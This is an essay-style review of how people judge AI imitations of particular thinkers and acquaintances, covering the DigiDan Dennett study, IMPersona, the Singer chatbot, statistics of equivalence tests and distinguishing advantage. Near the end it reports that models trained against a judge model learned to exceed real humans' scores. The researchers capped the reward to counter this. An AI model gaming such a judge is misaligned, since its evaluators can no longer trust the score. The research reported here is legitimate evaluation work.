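Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the underlying mistake as one of the most widespread in science. A study can find no significant difference because there isn't one large enough to matter, or because it had too few people or too much variation to detect one, and the p-value alone isn't enough to tell which. They recommend the equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) set out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

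An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, because the researcher assumes a difference large enough to matter until the data rule it out. The researcher decides beforehand how large that difference is and sets it as a margin on either side of equality. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences above the upper limit and below the lower one. If both succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying entirely within the margin, the researcher may call the two things equivalent, meaning that any difference is probably smaller than the margin. Drug regulators accept a generic medicine on this basis if the interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original's lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

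For the online participants, the 90% interval for accuracy runs from about 20% to 28%. An equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points around chance (15% to 25%) therefore fails. The test succeeds with a margin of ten points, but people who chose correctly among five options almost 30% of the time would then count as equivalent to guessers, and that accuracy converts to about 61% with two options. Schwitzgebel and colleagues set no margin in advance, and choosing ten points now because the data fit would not establish equivalence. With the five-point margin, a study would need about 190 online participants to have a four-in-five chance of demonstrating equivalence, even if they were all guessing.

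The Finnish test is even weaker evidence of equality. Excluding undecided games, judges were right in 17 of 33, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 67%. This gives fair reason to doubt that judges easily beat chance, but they might still be able to spot the machine two times out of three.

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a model passes by the usual criterion when a test fails to find a difference, which would also happen if interrogators clicked at random. They therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they were paying attention and could spot a bad imitation. This check is useful, but someone who can tell a person from ELIZA may still miss a subtler difference.

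### The best possible judge

All these figures describe particular people. Cryptographers need to know whether anyone at all could tell a coded message from random noise, and they measure a judge's "distinguishing advantage". The same measure applies here. A judge sees one text at a time and decides whether to accept it as the person's. The advantage is the share of the person's texts that the judge accepts minus the share of the model's texts that the judge accepts. A judge who accepts everything or tosses a coin has an advantage of 0, and a judge who accepts all of the person's texts and none of the model's has an advantage of 1.

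On the signal detection model, a judge with the Dennett experts' sensitivity of 1.05 could achieve an advantage of at most 0.40, by accepting about 70% of Dennett's answers and 30% of DigiDan's.

The largest advantage that any judge could have depends only on the two sources. Suppose that the person would write text s with probability P(s) and the model would produce it with probability Q(s). The best possible judge accepts exactly those texts that the person is more likely to write than the model is. If there were only three possible answers, which the person gave with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the best judge would accept only the first answer and have an advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In general the best judge's advantage is

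½ Σ |P(s) − Q(s)|,

summed over all possible texts. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same limit in terms of errors. For any detector, the false alarm rate on human text plus the miss rate on machine text is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, and the judge who compares P(s) with Q(s) achieves that minimum. If half the texts come from each source and the distance is 0.1, even the best possible judge classifies single texts correctly only 55% of the time.

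But this limit applies to a single text. A judge who sees many independent texts from the same source can combine the faint evidence in each, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best possible judge's error rate falls exponentially as the number of texts grows. Unless the two sources are exactly alike, that judge can tell them apart with enough texts. A judge who knew what to look for might easily detect a model from a hundred paragraphs even if nobody could reliably detect it from one.

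No real judge knows P and Q. Even Dennett couldn't have listed the probabilities of everything he might have written about free will. If a human panel does better than luck explains, the sources must differ by at least the panel's true advantage. But a panel that does no better than guessing may have missed a difference, so its result doesn't show that the sources are identical. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) argues more generally that any judge who uses only some of the available information can show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good".

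One of their examples is a model that always returns the same acceptable sentence. The person might have written that sentence, so a judge who sees it once has no reason to reject it. But if the person's answers would have varied widely, the total variation distance between the model's answers and the person's is close to 1.

They found a less extreme version in practice, in a program that wrote headlines for news stories. They lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words, from 1.0 to 0.7. Crowdworkers rated how typical each headline seemed. A classifier that used only these ratings to separate human headlines from machine ones was wrong 29% of the time at the higher temperature and 46% at the lower one, so by that measure the program had become almost indistinguishable from people. But when the classifier could also use each headline's probability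 under the program, its error rate fell from about 27% at the higher temperature to 13% at the lower one. Each of the program's headlines looked fine to a reader, but together they were more predictable than the headlines people write.

A panel can do much worse than the best possible judge. Suppose a philosopher never uses semicolons, and a model trained on badly scanned copies of her books puts exactly one in every paragraph. Specialists read 100 of her paragraphs and 100 of the model's. Judging by her views, humour and favourite examples, they accept 70 from each source as hers, so their advantage is 0. Yet anyone who rejected every paragraph with a semicolon would make no mistakes, so the total variation distance is 1. Adding more specialists who read the same way would not reveal this difference.

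The child's perfect score would not show how closely the model's philosophical views matched the thinker's, though, because counting semicolons would expose the model just as quickly however much it agreed with her.

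## Who counts as an expert judge, and what later tests found

The choice of judges partly determines what a test can detect, because judges who all look for the same things will miss the same clues. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose people who had read a great deal of Dennett, yet these specialists did not do detectably better than the philosophy blog readers. With only 25 specialists, the test could have missed a real advantage of ten points. Readers may also learn most of what helps them recognise a paragraph by Dennett from the first hundred pages they read, and little more from the next thousand.

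The judges in later tests included friends of the person imitated, writers trained in creative writing, senior academics and, in one case, the imitated authors themselves. All have some claim to be experts, but they know different things.

### Knowing the work, the person or the craft

Someone who has read a philosopher's books knows the views, usual arguments and favourite examples in them. This knowledge let the Dennett experts reject DigiDan's answer describing consciousness as a great unmeasured force, an answer the online participants rated highly. It helps less in judging a view the philosopher has formed since the last book, or a kind of writing the reader has never seen from the philosopher.

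A friend knows how the person types, jokes and takes criticism, and remembers shared events that no published text records, but may not have read the person's work. A philosopher's old roommate might recognise her text message about dinner at once without knowing what she thinks about free will.

Writers and editors notice rhythm, word choice and cliché. They can compare the style of two passages with a sample of an author's prose, even if they have never heard of the author.

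Familiarity with language models also helps, since a judge who knows how they tend to write can reject an imitation without considering the person it imitates. In *IMPersona*, people chatted with imitations of someone they knew, and the results were significantly related to both the judges' experience with AI and how often they texted.

### Friends and strangers

Guo compared judges who knew a volunteer with judges who didn't. Guo's team used the volunteer's archive of 72,652 messages to build five imitations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion weights. One used only fine-tuning, one only ordinary retrieval, and one only a memory system. Of the other two, one combined fine-tuning with retrieval and the other combined it with memory.

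The volunteer and the five imitations all answered 60 prompts. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the person had seen recently. The other half asked for opinions and preferences, such as whether the person cares more about facts or opinions when reading the news. Judges saw the six answers in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none of them was an immediate relative. Another five were strangers, who received a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

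The friends ranked the real answers first more often than any imitation's. The strangers ranked the answers from the model with memory but no fine-tuning above the real ones, far too consistently for chance to explain (p = 4.79 × 10⁻⁸). Presumably the strangers had formed an idea from the profile of what such a person would say, and the volunteer's real answers didn't fit it. The friends ranked the two imitations without fine-tuning lowest, including the one the strangers preferred, so a developer who tested only on strangers would have picked the wrong method.

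One prompt asked whether the volunteer was more drawn to big cities or slower, smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The model with fine-tuning alone replied that it was a tough choice because both had their appeal, then asked the question back. The model with memory alone leaned toward big cities but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down. Judges gave the evasive reply a slightly better average rank than the one closer to the volunteer's answer (3.33 against 3.67, where lower is better). The gap is tiny and comes from a single prompt, but it illustrates how a reply can sound like someone while leaving out what they think, and it fits the split between style and opinions that Guo found overall.

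The friends' success was modest. With five imitations sharing the remaining votes, the real answer could come first most often with only a fifth of first places. Guo also compared answers in pairs. The friends ranked the real answer above the best imitation, which combined fine-tuning with memory, significantly more often than below it (p = 0.006). Judging by the win rates Guo gives for other pairs, each comparison rests on roughly 230 to 290 rankings, which would mean the real answer won a little under 60% of the time. The Dennett experts' score is equivalent to picking the real answer from a pair about 77% of the time, but they had paragraphs to read, while the friends often had a single line.

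The rankings came from seven people judging one volunteer, so they weren't independent, and the p-values overstate the evidence. The volunteer may be unusually easy or hard to imitate. Qwen2.5-7B was far behind the leading models when Guo's paper appeared, so a stronger model might have closed the remaining gap.

Friends who can hold a conversation have more evidence to judge by. In *IMPersona*, 114 judges talked with one partner at a time, either one of 12 real people or a model imitating one of them. Judges accepted the real person as human 70.5% of the time and the best fine-tuned model 44.4% of the time. They accepted the best prompt-only model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 25% of the time. The judges' distinguishing advantage was therefore about 0.26 against the fine-tuned model and 0.46 against the prompted one.

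Judges learned after each chat who their partner had been, which should have helped them improve. Close relatives were still among those fooled, and judges mistook the real person for a machine almost 30% of the time. The successful model was small, with eight billion weights, and cost less than five dollars to train.

*IMPersona* used separate prompts for general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and personal ones, such as a favourite holiday. Raters scored how human the model seemed on a seven-point scale. When the fine-tuned model was given a memory of past messages, its average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general ones. Neither change is clearly larger than sampling error, but the pattern fits what we would expect if friends check the facts they know.

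In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, interrogators could compare a friend directly with an impersonator. When all the players were human, interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. The team then tested a system it had built to imitate one of its members. In ten rounds, the system competed against a friend of that member who was also impersonating him, and interrogators chose the system seven times. In another 20 games, the system competed against the member himself, and interrogators chose him 13 times.

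Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95% interval for the second runs from 43% to 82%, so it is consistent with either a perfect imitation or a fairly poor one. The interrogators didn't know that a machine was playing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it.

In interviews after the all-human games, players described the clues they had used, which Wellyanto and colleagues sorted into 12 types. Most groups seem to have relied on four: word choice, typing habits such as typos and emojis, signs of diligence, and sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, even though friends know a good deal about each other's. The set topics partly explain this, because friends are unlikely to disagree about whether to save people from a runaway train. Still, a judge who identifies someone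 by their emojis hasn't tested whether the other player shares that person's values.

Friends often recognised the machine because it overdid the style, with too many emojis and "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. One friend called the other player incompetent and found the lack of reaction suspicious, because the real man "would've pushed back". This clue was closer to character than style. The friend was predicting how the target would respond, which is a better test of an imitation than recognising a catchphrase.

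Closeness seemed to help both interrogators and impersonators. Of the ten all-human groups, the closest never identified the target, while the next two closest always did. Human impersonators won 13 of the 30 rounds, but this doesn't show that the winners could be trusted to make the target's decisions.

### Trained readers and human rivals

The largest test of style used judges who knew the craft of writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment as Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 2026 paper. In that experiment, language models and trained writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors, including Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The prompted models worked from the same instructions as the writers. For each of 30 living authors on the list, the researchers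 then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works and had it write one passage.

Judges compared two imitations, one human and one machine, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers themselves, who were not shown their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. The table gives the results from the paper's revised version. An odds ratio above 1 favours the machine.

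| Readers | Machine imitation | Closer to the author's style: odds ratio | Machine chosen | Better written: odds ratio | Machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| General | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. An odds ratio of 8.16 might suggest that readers picked the machine eight times for every time they picked the human, which would be 89% of the time. But Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of picking the machine's passage by the odds of picking the human's. In a choice between two, the second figure is just the first turned upside down, so if readers pick the machine with probability p, the ratio is

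(p / (1 − p))².

When p is 0.74, the odds are about 2.85, and their square is about 8.1. The paper gives the four percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the same formula gives those for the prompted models.

The trained writers' preferences look stronger in the 2026 paper, probably because it reports the majority verdict of the three writers who judged each pair. If each of the three independently prefers the human's passage 73.5% of the time, a majority will prefer it about 82.7% of the time, the figure in that paper. By the same calculation, 58% becomes 62%.

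Readers judged the machines against other imitators, not against the authors themselves. For the style comparison, they saw the author's original passage beside the two imitations, as the standard. The results therefore show that a fine-tuned model can sound more like Atwood than a talented writing student does, but not whether readers could tell the model from Atwood.

The students also had less to work from than the fine-tuned models. They received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain, while each fine-tuned model was trained on everything the author had published. The comparison is fair for the paper's question, which is whether machine imitations could compete with human writing in the market. The paper argues that training on an author's books without permission shouldn't count as fair use under American copyright law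 when the model is meant to imitate that author. But the comparison shows little about how closely the model matches the author.

Readers also didn't need to know the author, because they had the original in front of them and could judge likeness by comparing three passages. The trained readers' skill showed in how much they agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement on the style of the prompted imitations was 0.58, compared with 0.10 for the general readers.

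However, the trained readers were partly reacting to signs that a machine had written the text. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less the trained readers liked it, and the number of clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. General readers cared much less about how machine-like a passage was. Fine-tuning removed most of these signs, which had been the trained readers' main reason for rejecting the machine's work. A craft expert may therefore reject a quite good likeness of the author because it is badly written, or accept a well-written imitation that the author's devoted readers would find unconvincing.

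The study collected 10,920 judgments, but those on fine-tuning all concern 30 machine passages, one for each author, so a single unusually good or bad passage could decide an author's result. The overall pattern doesn't depend on a few such passages, since readers preferred the machine's style for 29 of the 30 authors. Training on more of an author's writing made little difference.

All the imitators also worked from a summary of what happened in the author's original passage, so neither the students nor the models had to decide what Atwood would find worth describing or what she would make of it.

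### A novelist tests her friends

Vauhini Vara, a novelist and journalist, persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model trained on her own books. Her New Yorker essay "What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?" describes the trial, which did include the author's real prose. She asked seven readers to distinguish passages of her unfinished novel from the model's writing, and none correctly identified more than half the passages.

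One of the seven, Karan Mahajan, is an old friend of Vara's who knew her work, and a novelist who teaches writing at Brown University. He also mistook the model's writing for hers. In an interview for Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, Vara recalled that a mutual friend had expected Mahajan to do much better than the others.

Vara told Literary Hub that she chose passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple of her own that she thought could pass for AI. Choosing her least recognisable passages biases the test in the same direction as choosing the model's best answers, which the Dennett team had refused to do. If each passage was a simple choice between Vara and the model, seven people guessing at random would all score half or less only about one time in 14 with four passages, and one time in 27 with ten. So the readers may well have been misled rather than merely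 unsure, as one would expect if the human passages were chosen because they looked like a machine's.

Using the unfinished novel also made the test harder for readers who knew Vara's earlier books. Vara prides herself on doing something new with every project, and said it hurt her sense of originality that a model trained on her past work could imitate a book she hadn't yet published. The test, with seven readers and a handful of passages, was too small to show why the imitation worked. The new book may resemble the old ones more than she thought, or her readers may have been comparing the passages with her earlier books, which would have favored a model trained on them.

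Authors aren't perfect judges of their own prose either. In the same interview, the novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan described receiving a student's paper that attributed a sentence to her novel *Brotherless Night*. The sentence sounded like her, but she couldn't remember writing it, and she had to search the book to find out that she hadn't.

Reports of these experiments are sometimes unclear about what the judges were comparing. Literary Hub says that in Chakrabarty's research, creative writing students preferred AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz to the authors' own writing, or couldn't tell the difference. In the published study, the passages that judges liked less than the AI's were by other writing students.

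### Replicas of scholars

Researchers have built several replicas of living scholars besides DigiDan and the untested e-Schwitz, but most evaluations of them have not tested whether experts can tell the replica from the scholar.

*AUTOGEN* (2023) describes four versions of GPT-3 that the bioethicists Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu made with colleagues. They fine-tuned one on each of the three men's publications, and the fourth on all three sets together. The models drafted a paper's introduction from its title and abstract. Many of the drafts were better than ordinary GPT-3's in format, style and new ideas, but their quality also varied more.

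The team did the judging themselves, and *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, their reply to critics, describes this evaluation as informal. The person being imitated can say with more authority than anyone else whether they agree with a draft. But the team knew what they had built and hoped it would work. They also compared their models with general GPT-3, and a draft can be better than GPT-3's and still be one the imitated person would never have written.

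The reply ends with a sentence from one of the AUTOGEN models, recommending that academics work with the technology instead of trying to restrict it. The authors say they endorse this sentence. The rest of the article argues for the same thing, so almost any competent model that had read it could have produced the sentence. Their endorsement shows that they agree with the conclusion, but not that the model captured anything particular to them.

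They also point out that if a scholar has published little, the model's general training will influence the answer more than the fine-tuning does, so personalisation is a matter of degree. An expert who approves of a replica's answer may be approving of what an average, well-informed writer would say about the subject.

Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, tried to reproduce scholars' reasoning more than their voice. They built replicas of two prominent scholars of cultural heritage by giving GPT-5.4 instructions based on the scholars' publications, without fine-tuning it. The instructions described recurring features they had extracted from the texts, such as how each scholar defines a problem, what the scholar counts as good evidence and which arguments the scholar refuses to accept. They kept a feature only if it appeared in at least two separate texts or three separate arguments.

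The replicas commented on a real doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lectures and debated each other. Three senior academics assessed the results and placed both replicas at senior lecturer level or above. They also consistently judged one replica better at drawing conceptual boundaries and the other better at turning concepts into workable research. Deng and Liu regard this contrast as strong evidence that they had captured how each scholar reasons.

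The contrast suggests that the instructions changed the model's behaviour. But the academics graded the quality of the work, and nobody asked the real scholars to comment on the same proposal or review the same manuscript. A replica could give a doctoral student excellent advice and still approve a project that the scholar would have rejected. Much of the quality may also come from GPT-5.4 itself. Leading chatbots without the instructions fell short in the author's judgment, but the paper doesn't tabulate those trials. One of the scholars inspected their own replica in a formal meeting. That scholar's verdict would have been more informative than another grade, but Deng and Liu don't report it.

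Other researchers have replaced judges with automatic scoring, which lets them test models of far more people than a panel of specialists could assess. *MirrorMind* (2025) introduces a test called Sci-Twin, which covers 200 scientists from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications for each. It has 16 questions per scientist, half about facts and half about style, and the researchers say it measures whether a model reasons and decides as the scientist would. But the factual questions are only about whether the scientist has worked on a given concept, which anyone could answer from a list of the scientist's publications.

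## The typical answer and the person's actual answer

Specialists who judge an imitation of a philosopher usually know the philosopher from books and articles, so they tend to pick the typical answer, the one that best fits those writings as a whole. The actual answer is the one the philosopher gives when asked now. The two agree on most familiar questions, so a judge who looks for the typical answer also finds the actual one. They differ when the philosopher has changed position or gives an unexpected reply to an old question.

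### Could a robot have beliefs?

This happened when Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett and DigiDan whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. They also asked whether human beings differ importantly from a chess-playing machine, to which we can ascribe beliefs and desires as convenient fictions.

In a two-sentence answer, Dennett wrote that people had already built "digital boxes of truths", but that these machines had no beliefs because they weren't autonomous agents and couldn't act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to have a baby. Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked one of DigiDan's answers, according to which some robots already have beliefs and desires. Its example was the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT.

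The two answers conflict about existing machines. They are closer on whether a robot could ever have beliefs, since Dennett jokingly treats babies as robots that have them.

DigiDan's answer fits the intentional stance, the idea that made Dennett famous. We can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, believes the queen is under threat, and will act rationally on that belief and desire. Working out the move from the physics of the circuits or the details of the program would take far too long. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires just is to be something whose behaviour we can predict well in this way, and he explicitly included chess machines. Schwitzgebel recalls in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots.

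Schwitzgebel therefore defends the experts. He argues that they avoided Dennett's answer because it conflicted with views Dennett had held for most of his career. On this question the model fooled them because its answer differed from Dennett's. If it had denied, as Dennett did, that existing machines have beliefs, it would probably have fooled fewer people.

Schwitzgebel explains the mismatch by saying that Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI by the end of his life, but that the writings expressing this scepticism make up only a small part of his work. Dennett's comment at the time suggests a smaller change. In July 2022 he told the team that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer. He still insisted that chess computers are very limited agents "of sorts", and that the intentional stance predicts their moves by attributing to them beliefs about the pieces and the rules,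 and a desire for checkmate, which is close to his old theory. In his answer, he may have been thinking only of machines that store and derive truths, and not of machines that act. His essay on counterfeit people, the best-known statement of his later worries, came out in May 2023, well after he wrote the answer.

DigiDan's four answers didn't give a settled view either. According to one, a robot with beliefs is possible but very difficult to build, and perhaps nobody is working on one. Only one expert picked this answer, which contradicts the one about Brooks's robots. Eight picked another, an argument that a chess computer has no "extra wonderful" internal representations that humans lack. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that few people would think this needed arguing.

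### Free will and a book from 2003

More experts also picked a DigiDan answer than Dennett's on whether human beings have free will and which kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has free will, and that we would have to institutionalize a person who lost this ability. Eight experts picked his answer, while 11 picked the DigiDan answer, which called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained.

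The distinction is common among compatibilists, philosophers who think we can be free even if physical forces determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, which probably explains the answer's appeal. But the answer ends after 39 words, before it reaches the question of whether people have free will, probably because the team cut it to length. The experts still preferred it to another DigiDan answer, which got five votes even though it opened with a plain yes, as Dennett's did in effect.

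With 25 experts, a lead of 11 to 8 could easily be luck, and even 11 to 5 on the robot question isn't conclusive by itself. But the 302 blog readers also did worst on these two questions, picking Dennett's answer 35% of the time on each.

A third DigiDan answer about free will describes Dennett as working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, due out next year. The book came out in 2003, but one expert still picked this answer. Another DigiDan answer refers to *Intuition Pumps*, published in 2013, as Dennett's new book.

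These errors are a natural result of the training. The team fine-tuned DigiDan on segments of text with blank prompts. Nothing marked a paragraph from an early book as older than one from a recent interview, and both counted equally. The model could therefore answer a question asked in 2022 with a view Dennett held in 2002.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested giving recent writings more weight, which might have prevented the answer about robots. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible, but warned that relying too heavily on a small set of texts could make a model's output strange or unstable. In Guo's study, an imitation of one volunteer improved as the team added older messages to its memory, up to about eight years' worth, and then got slightly worse. But Guo measured the imitation by how many words and phrases it shared with the volunteer's real replies, so the result may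 have little to do with changes of opinion.

### Which Dennett is the target?

Someone building a model of Dennett has to decide whether it should give the answer typical of his writings, the answer he would give when asked, or the answer he would give after more thought. These answers differ on whether robots have beliefs. The typical answer is that some existing machines do. When asked, Dennett said that the machines he had in mind had no beliefs. Given more time, he would have added that chess computers are limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs.

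The right choice depends on what the model is for. A student writing about the intentional stance needs Dennett's published theory, preferably with dates. A campaigner who wants to know whether Dennett would have signed a letter about robot rights needs his current view. Someone who wants a replica as an adviser presumably wants the philosopher's considered view rather than a hasty answer.

Karpus and Strasser use the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity to think about the choice. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning how many beliefs, desires, memories and other traits carry over from one time to another. Connectedness comes in degrees, so someone who says they are a different person than they were ten years ago may be literally correct. If Parfit is right, a model trained on five decades of writing might have a good deal in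 common with the Dennett of 1987 and less with the Dennett of 2022.

Karpus and Strasser expect most replicas to be less closely connected to a person than that person is to their own earlier self. They recommend telling anyone who uses a replica how strong its connection to the person is. They admit this would be hard. A single figure would also be misleading for a thinker who had changed a great deal.

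A thinker's considered view is the hardest for a model to reproduce. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested to Schwitzgebel that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible. In Dennett's terms, he said, GPT-3 was neither a "Popperian" reasoner, which learns by testing hypotheses, nor a "Gregorian" one, which can build and use tools for thinking. A Gregorian DigiDan that was free to develop might have reached Dennett's later conclusion by itself.

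If GPT-3 had reasoned at length before answering, it might have reached Dennett's answer or a different one. Two of Dennett's students could start from the same books, reason carefully for ten years and still disagree about robots. Newer models do reason at length, which makes their answers better thought out but not necessarily the ones Dennett would give.

### Fidelity and novelty

Schwitzgebel returned to the robot question in 2025 because of a conference talk by Bhavya Sharma, the student who built e-Schwitz. Sharma argued that builders of replicas face a trade-off between fidelity to the original texts and novelty. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote the texts. Most users want it to combine ideas, answer new questions or speculate, but if it goes too far from the texts, its answers become random or generic and stop resembling the thinker's.

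Sharma compares this to an algorithm that recommends restaurants. You don't want it to recommend only places where you already eat, or to pick places at random. If you usually like Mexican or Indian food, a cautious setting might suggest another Mexican or Indian restaurant, and a bolder one might suggest a new Thai place that people with similar tastes rate highly.

The comparison works well for the average user of a replica, but a replica can be faithful to the texts without being faithful to the person. Dennett's own answer on robots was less faithful to his writings than DigiDan's, but it was completely faithful to Dennett as he was that day. Making DigiDan's answers more novel wouldn't reliably have produced his, because there are many ways to depart from a body of work and the author takes only one. In the restaurant case, the diner might have become a vegetarian last week, and then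 no setting between the usual steakhouse and a new steakhouse would help.

Generic answers are also a danger. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and others, 2025) found almost no correlation between people's ratings of privacy violations and those of their digital twins. As Wellyanto and colleagues note, such a model can match a population without matching the individual, so the typical answer may not be typical of that person.

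### Peter Singer and his chatbot

A defender of replicas could reply that the typical answer is sometimes better than the person's actual answer. Dennett answered a complicated question in 49 words, while DigiDan's answer drew on everything Dennett had published about belief. Schwitzgebel thinks DigiDan arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett did.

The philosopher Matti Häyry makes this argument about a chatbot of Peter Singer, the utilitarian known for his work on animals and global poverty. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot with Singer's help, using detailed prompts and retrieval from Singer's writings and interviews. In *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), Häyry interviews the chatbot and Singer comments on its answers.

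Häyry asked whether researchers should, as a precaution, stop experimenting on *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm that meets some scientific criteria for sentience. The chatbot recommended ethical scrutiny and appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that we should err on the side of caution when we are unsure whether something does harm.

Singer found nothing really wrong in the interview, but was puzzled by the appeal to precaution. He explained that for a utilitarian, precaution is only a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster, not an independent principle. He would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons probably can't feel pain. He would also have pointed out that farting in public isn't a crime, to challenge Häyry's claim that we may not expose other people to disgusting smells.

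In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry (2025) points out that a philosopher who explains his earlier work is interpreting it, just as the chatbot is, and asks why his latest interpretation should override all others. A well-trained chatbot might show what a philosopher's work as a whole implies. If Singer's work implies more caution than he now accepts, he may be hindering his own philosophy.

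In Singer's case the evidence for this is weak. Häyry's first question contained the words "in the name of precaution", so the chatbot's caution may have come from the question. Häyry remembers the chatbot starting with a utilitarian defence of the research and only gradually favouring precaution, but in the published interview it recommends caution in its first reply. Ghose had also instructed it to be friendly at all times, and both Häyry and Singer noticed that it avoided confrontation. Its caution about worms may therefore have come more from Häyry's wording and Ghose's instructions than from Singer's books.

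The argument works better for Dennett. His published theory counts chess machines as having beliefs, specialists recognised it, and he thought his reply needed another sentence. A reader who wants a summary of Dennett's philosophy of mind would probably find the paragraph about Brooks's robots more useful than the joke about the baby.

A summary of the work can't settle what its author believes. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) replied that he has a great advantage over Hegel because he is still alive. If the chatbot's answer differs from his, he can admit that his past writings suggest it, explain why he now thinks they were mistaken, and leave readers to decide whose reasons are better. Singer also thinks the chatbot makes changes in his views easier to see.

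Gibson (2025), in *PSai*, adds that a living author can say whether a replica has misread the work or has correctly stated a view the author no longer holds. The builder would need to fix the first error by improving the model's reading and the second by updating its sources. A panel of specialists can catch the misreading, but they can't catch the outdated view if the author hasn't yet published the new one.

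The Singer chatbot also shows that a replica can get the views right and still be easy to spot. Singer told Ghose that an early version was accurate about his views but had the wrong style (Ghose, 2025, *Is that what I think like?*). The chatbot used the word "delves", which Singer dislikes and never uses. A judge who knew this could have identified the machine at once.

### Choosing the model that fools more experts

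Ghose revises the chatbot partly based on Singer's comments, including whether he would say something like the chatbot's answer and, if not, what he would say instead. This pushes the chatbot toward Singer's actual answers, whereas a developer who relies on expert judges will push a model toward the typical ones.

Suppose a developer has two models of Dennett that write equally well, one that always gives his typical answer and one that always gives his actual answer. The developer shows their paragraphs to experts and keeps the model they more often take for Dennett. If the experts vote as they did on robots in the experiment, the typical answer gets 11 votes out of 25 and the actual answer gets 5, so the developer discards the model that agrees with Dennett.

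On the other eight questions in the study, more experts picked Dennett's own answer than any other, so agreeing with him usually pays. The trouble is that the two models give the same answer to most questions, and those questions can't separate them. If the typical and actual answers differ on a share q of questions, and experts pick the typical answer with probability a and the actual one with probability b, the typical model outscores the other by

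q(a − b).

If q = 0.1, and a = 0.44 and b = 0.20 as in the robot question, the typical model leads by 2.4 percentage points even though it disagrees with Dennett on a tenth of the questions. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real answers differed in style as well as content. But if experts do prefer the typical answer, a developer who recruited more of them would become more confident in the wrong choice.

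A developer can also train a model on such judgments directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, did this with imitations of individual people who talk to chatbots or post on Reddit. A second language model acted as the judge. It saw a user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and the imitation's reply, and gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the imitation's did. The imitation's reward was

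(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

so scores above 5 earned nothing extra. The team added this cap because in early experiments the models had learned to produce replies that the judge found substantially more human than those of the actual humans.

The training worked well enough that people who compared the replies picked the imitation's over the user's 57% of the time in chat and 50% of the time on Reddit.

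Training the model to pass as the user also didn't make the content of its replies worse, which is evidence against the worry about tuning. Wang and colleagues trained another version to match the content of the user's real reply, and the two versions scored about the same on similarity of content. On a dataset not used in training, they scored 0.319 and 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.179 before this stage of training. Learning to pass as someone evidently also brought the model's replies closer to what that person would say, which makes sense if most people's messages are in character most of the time.

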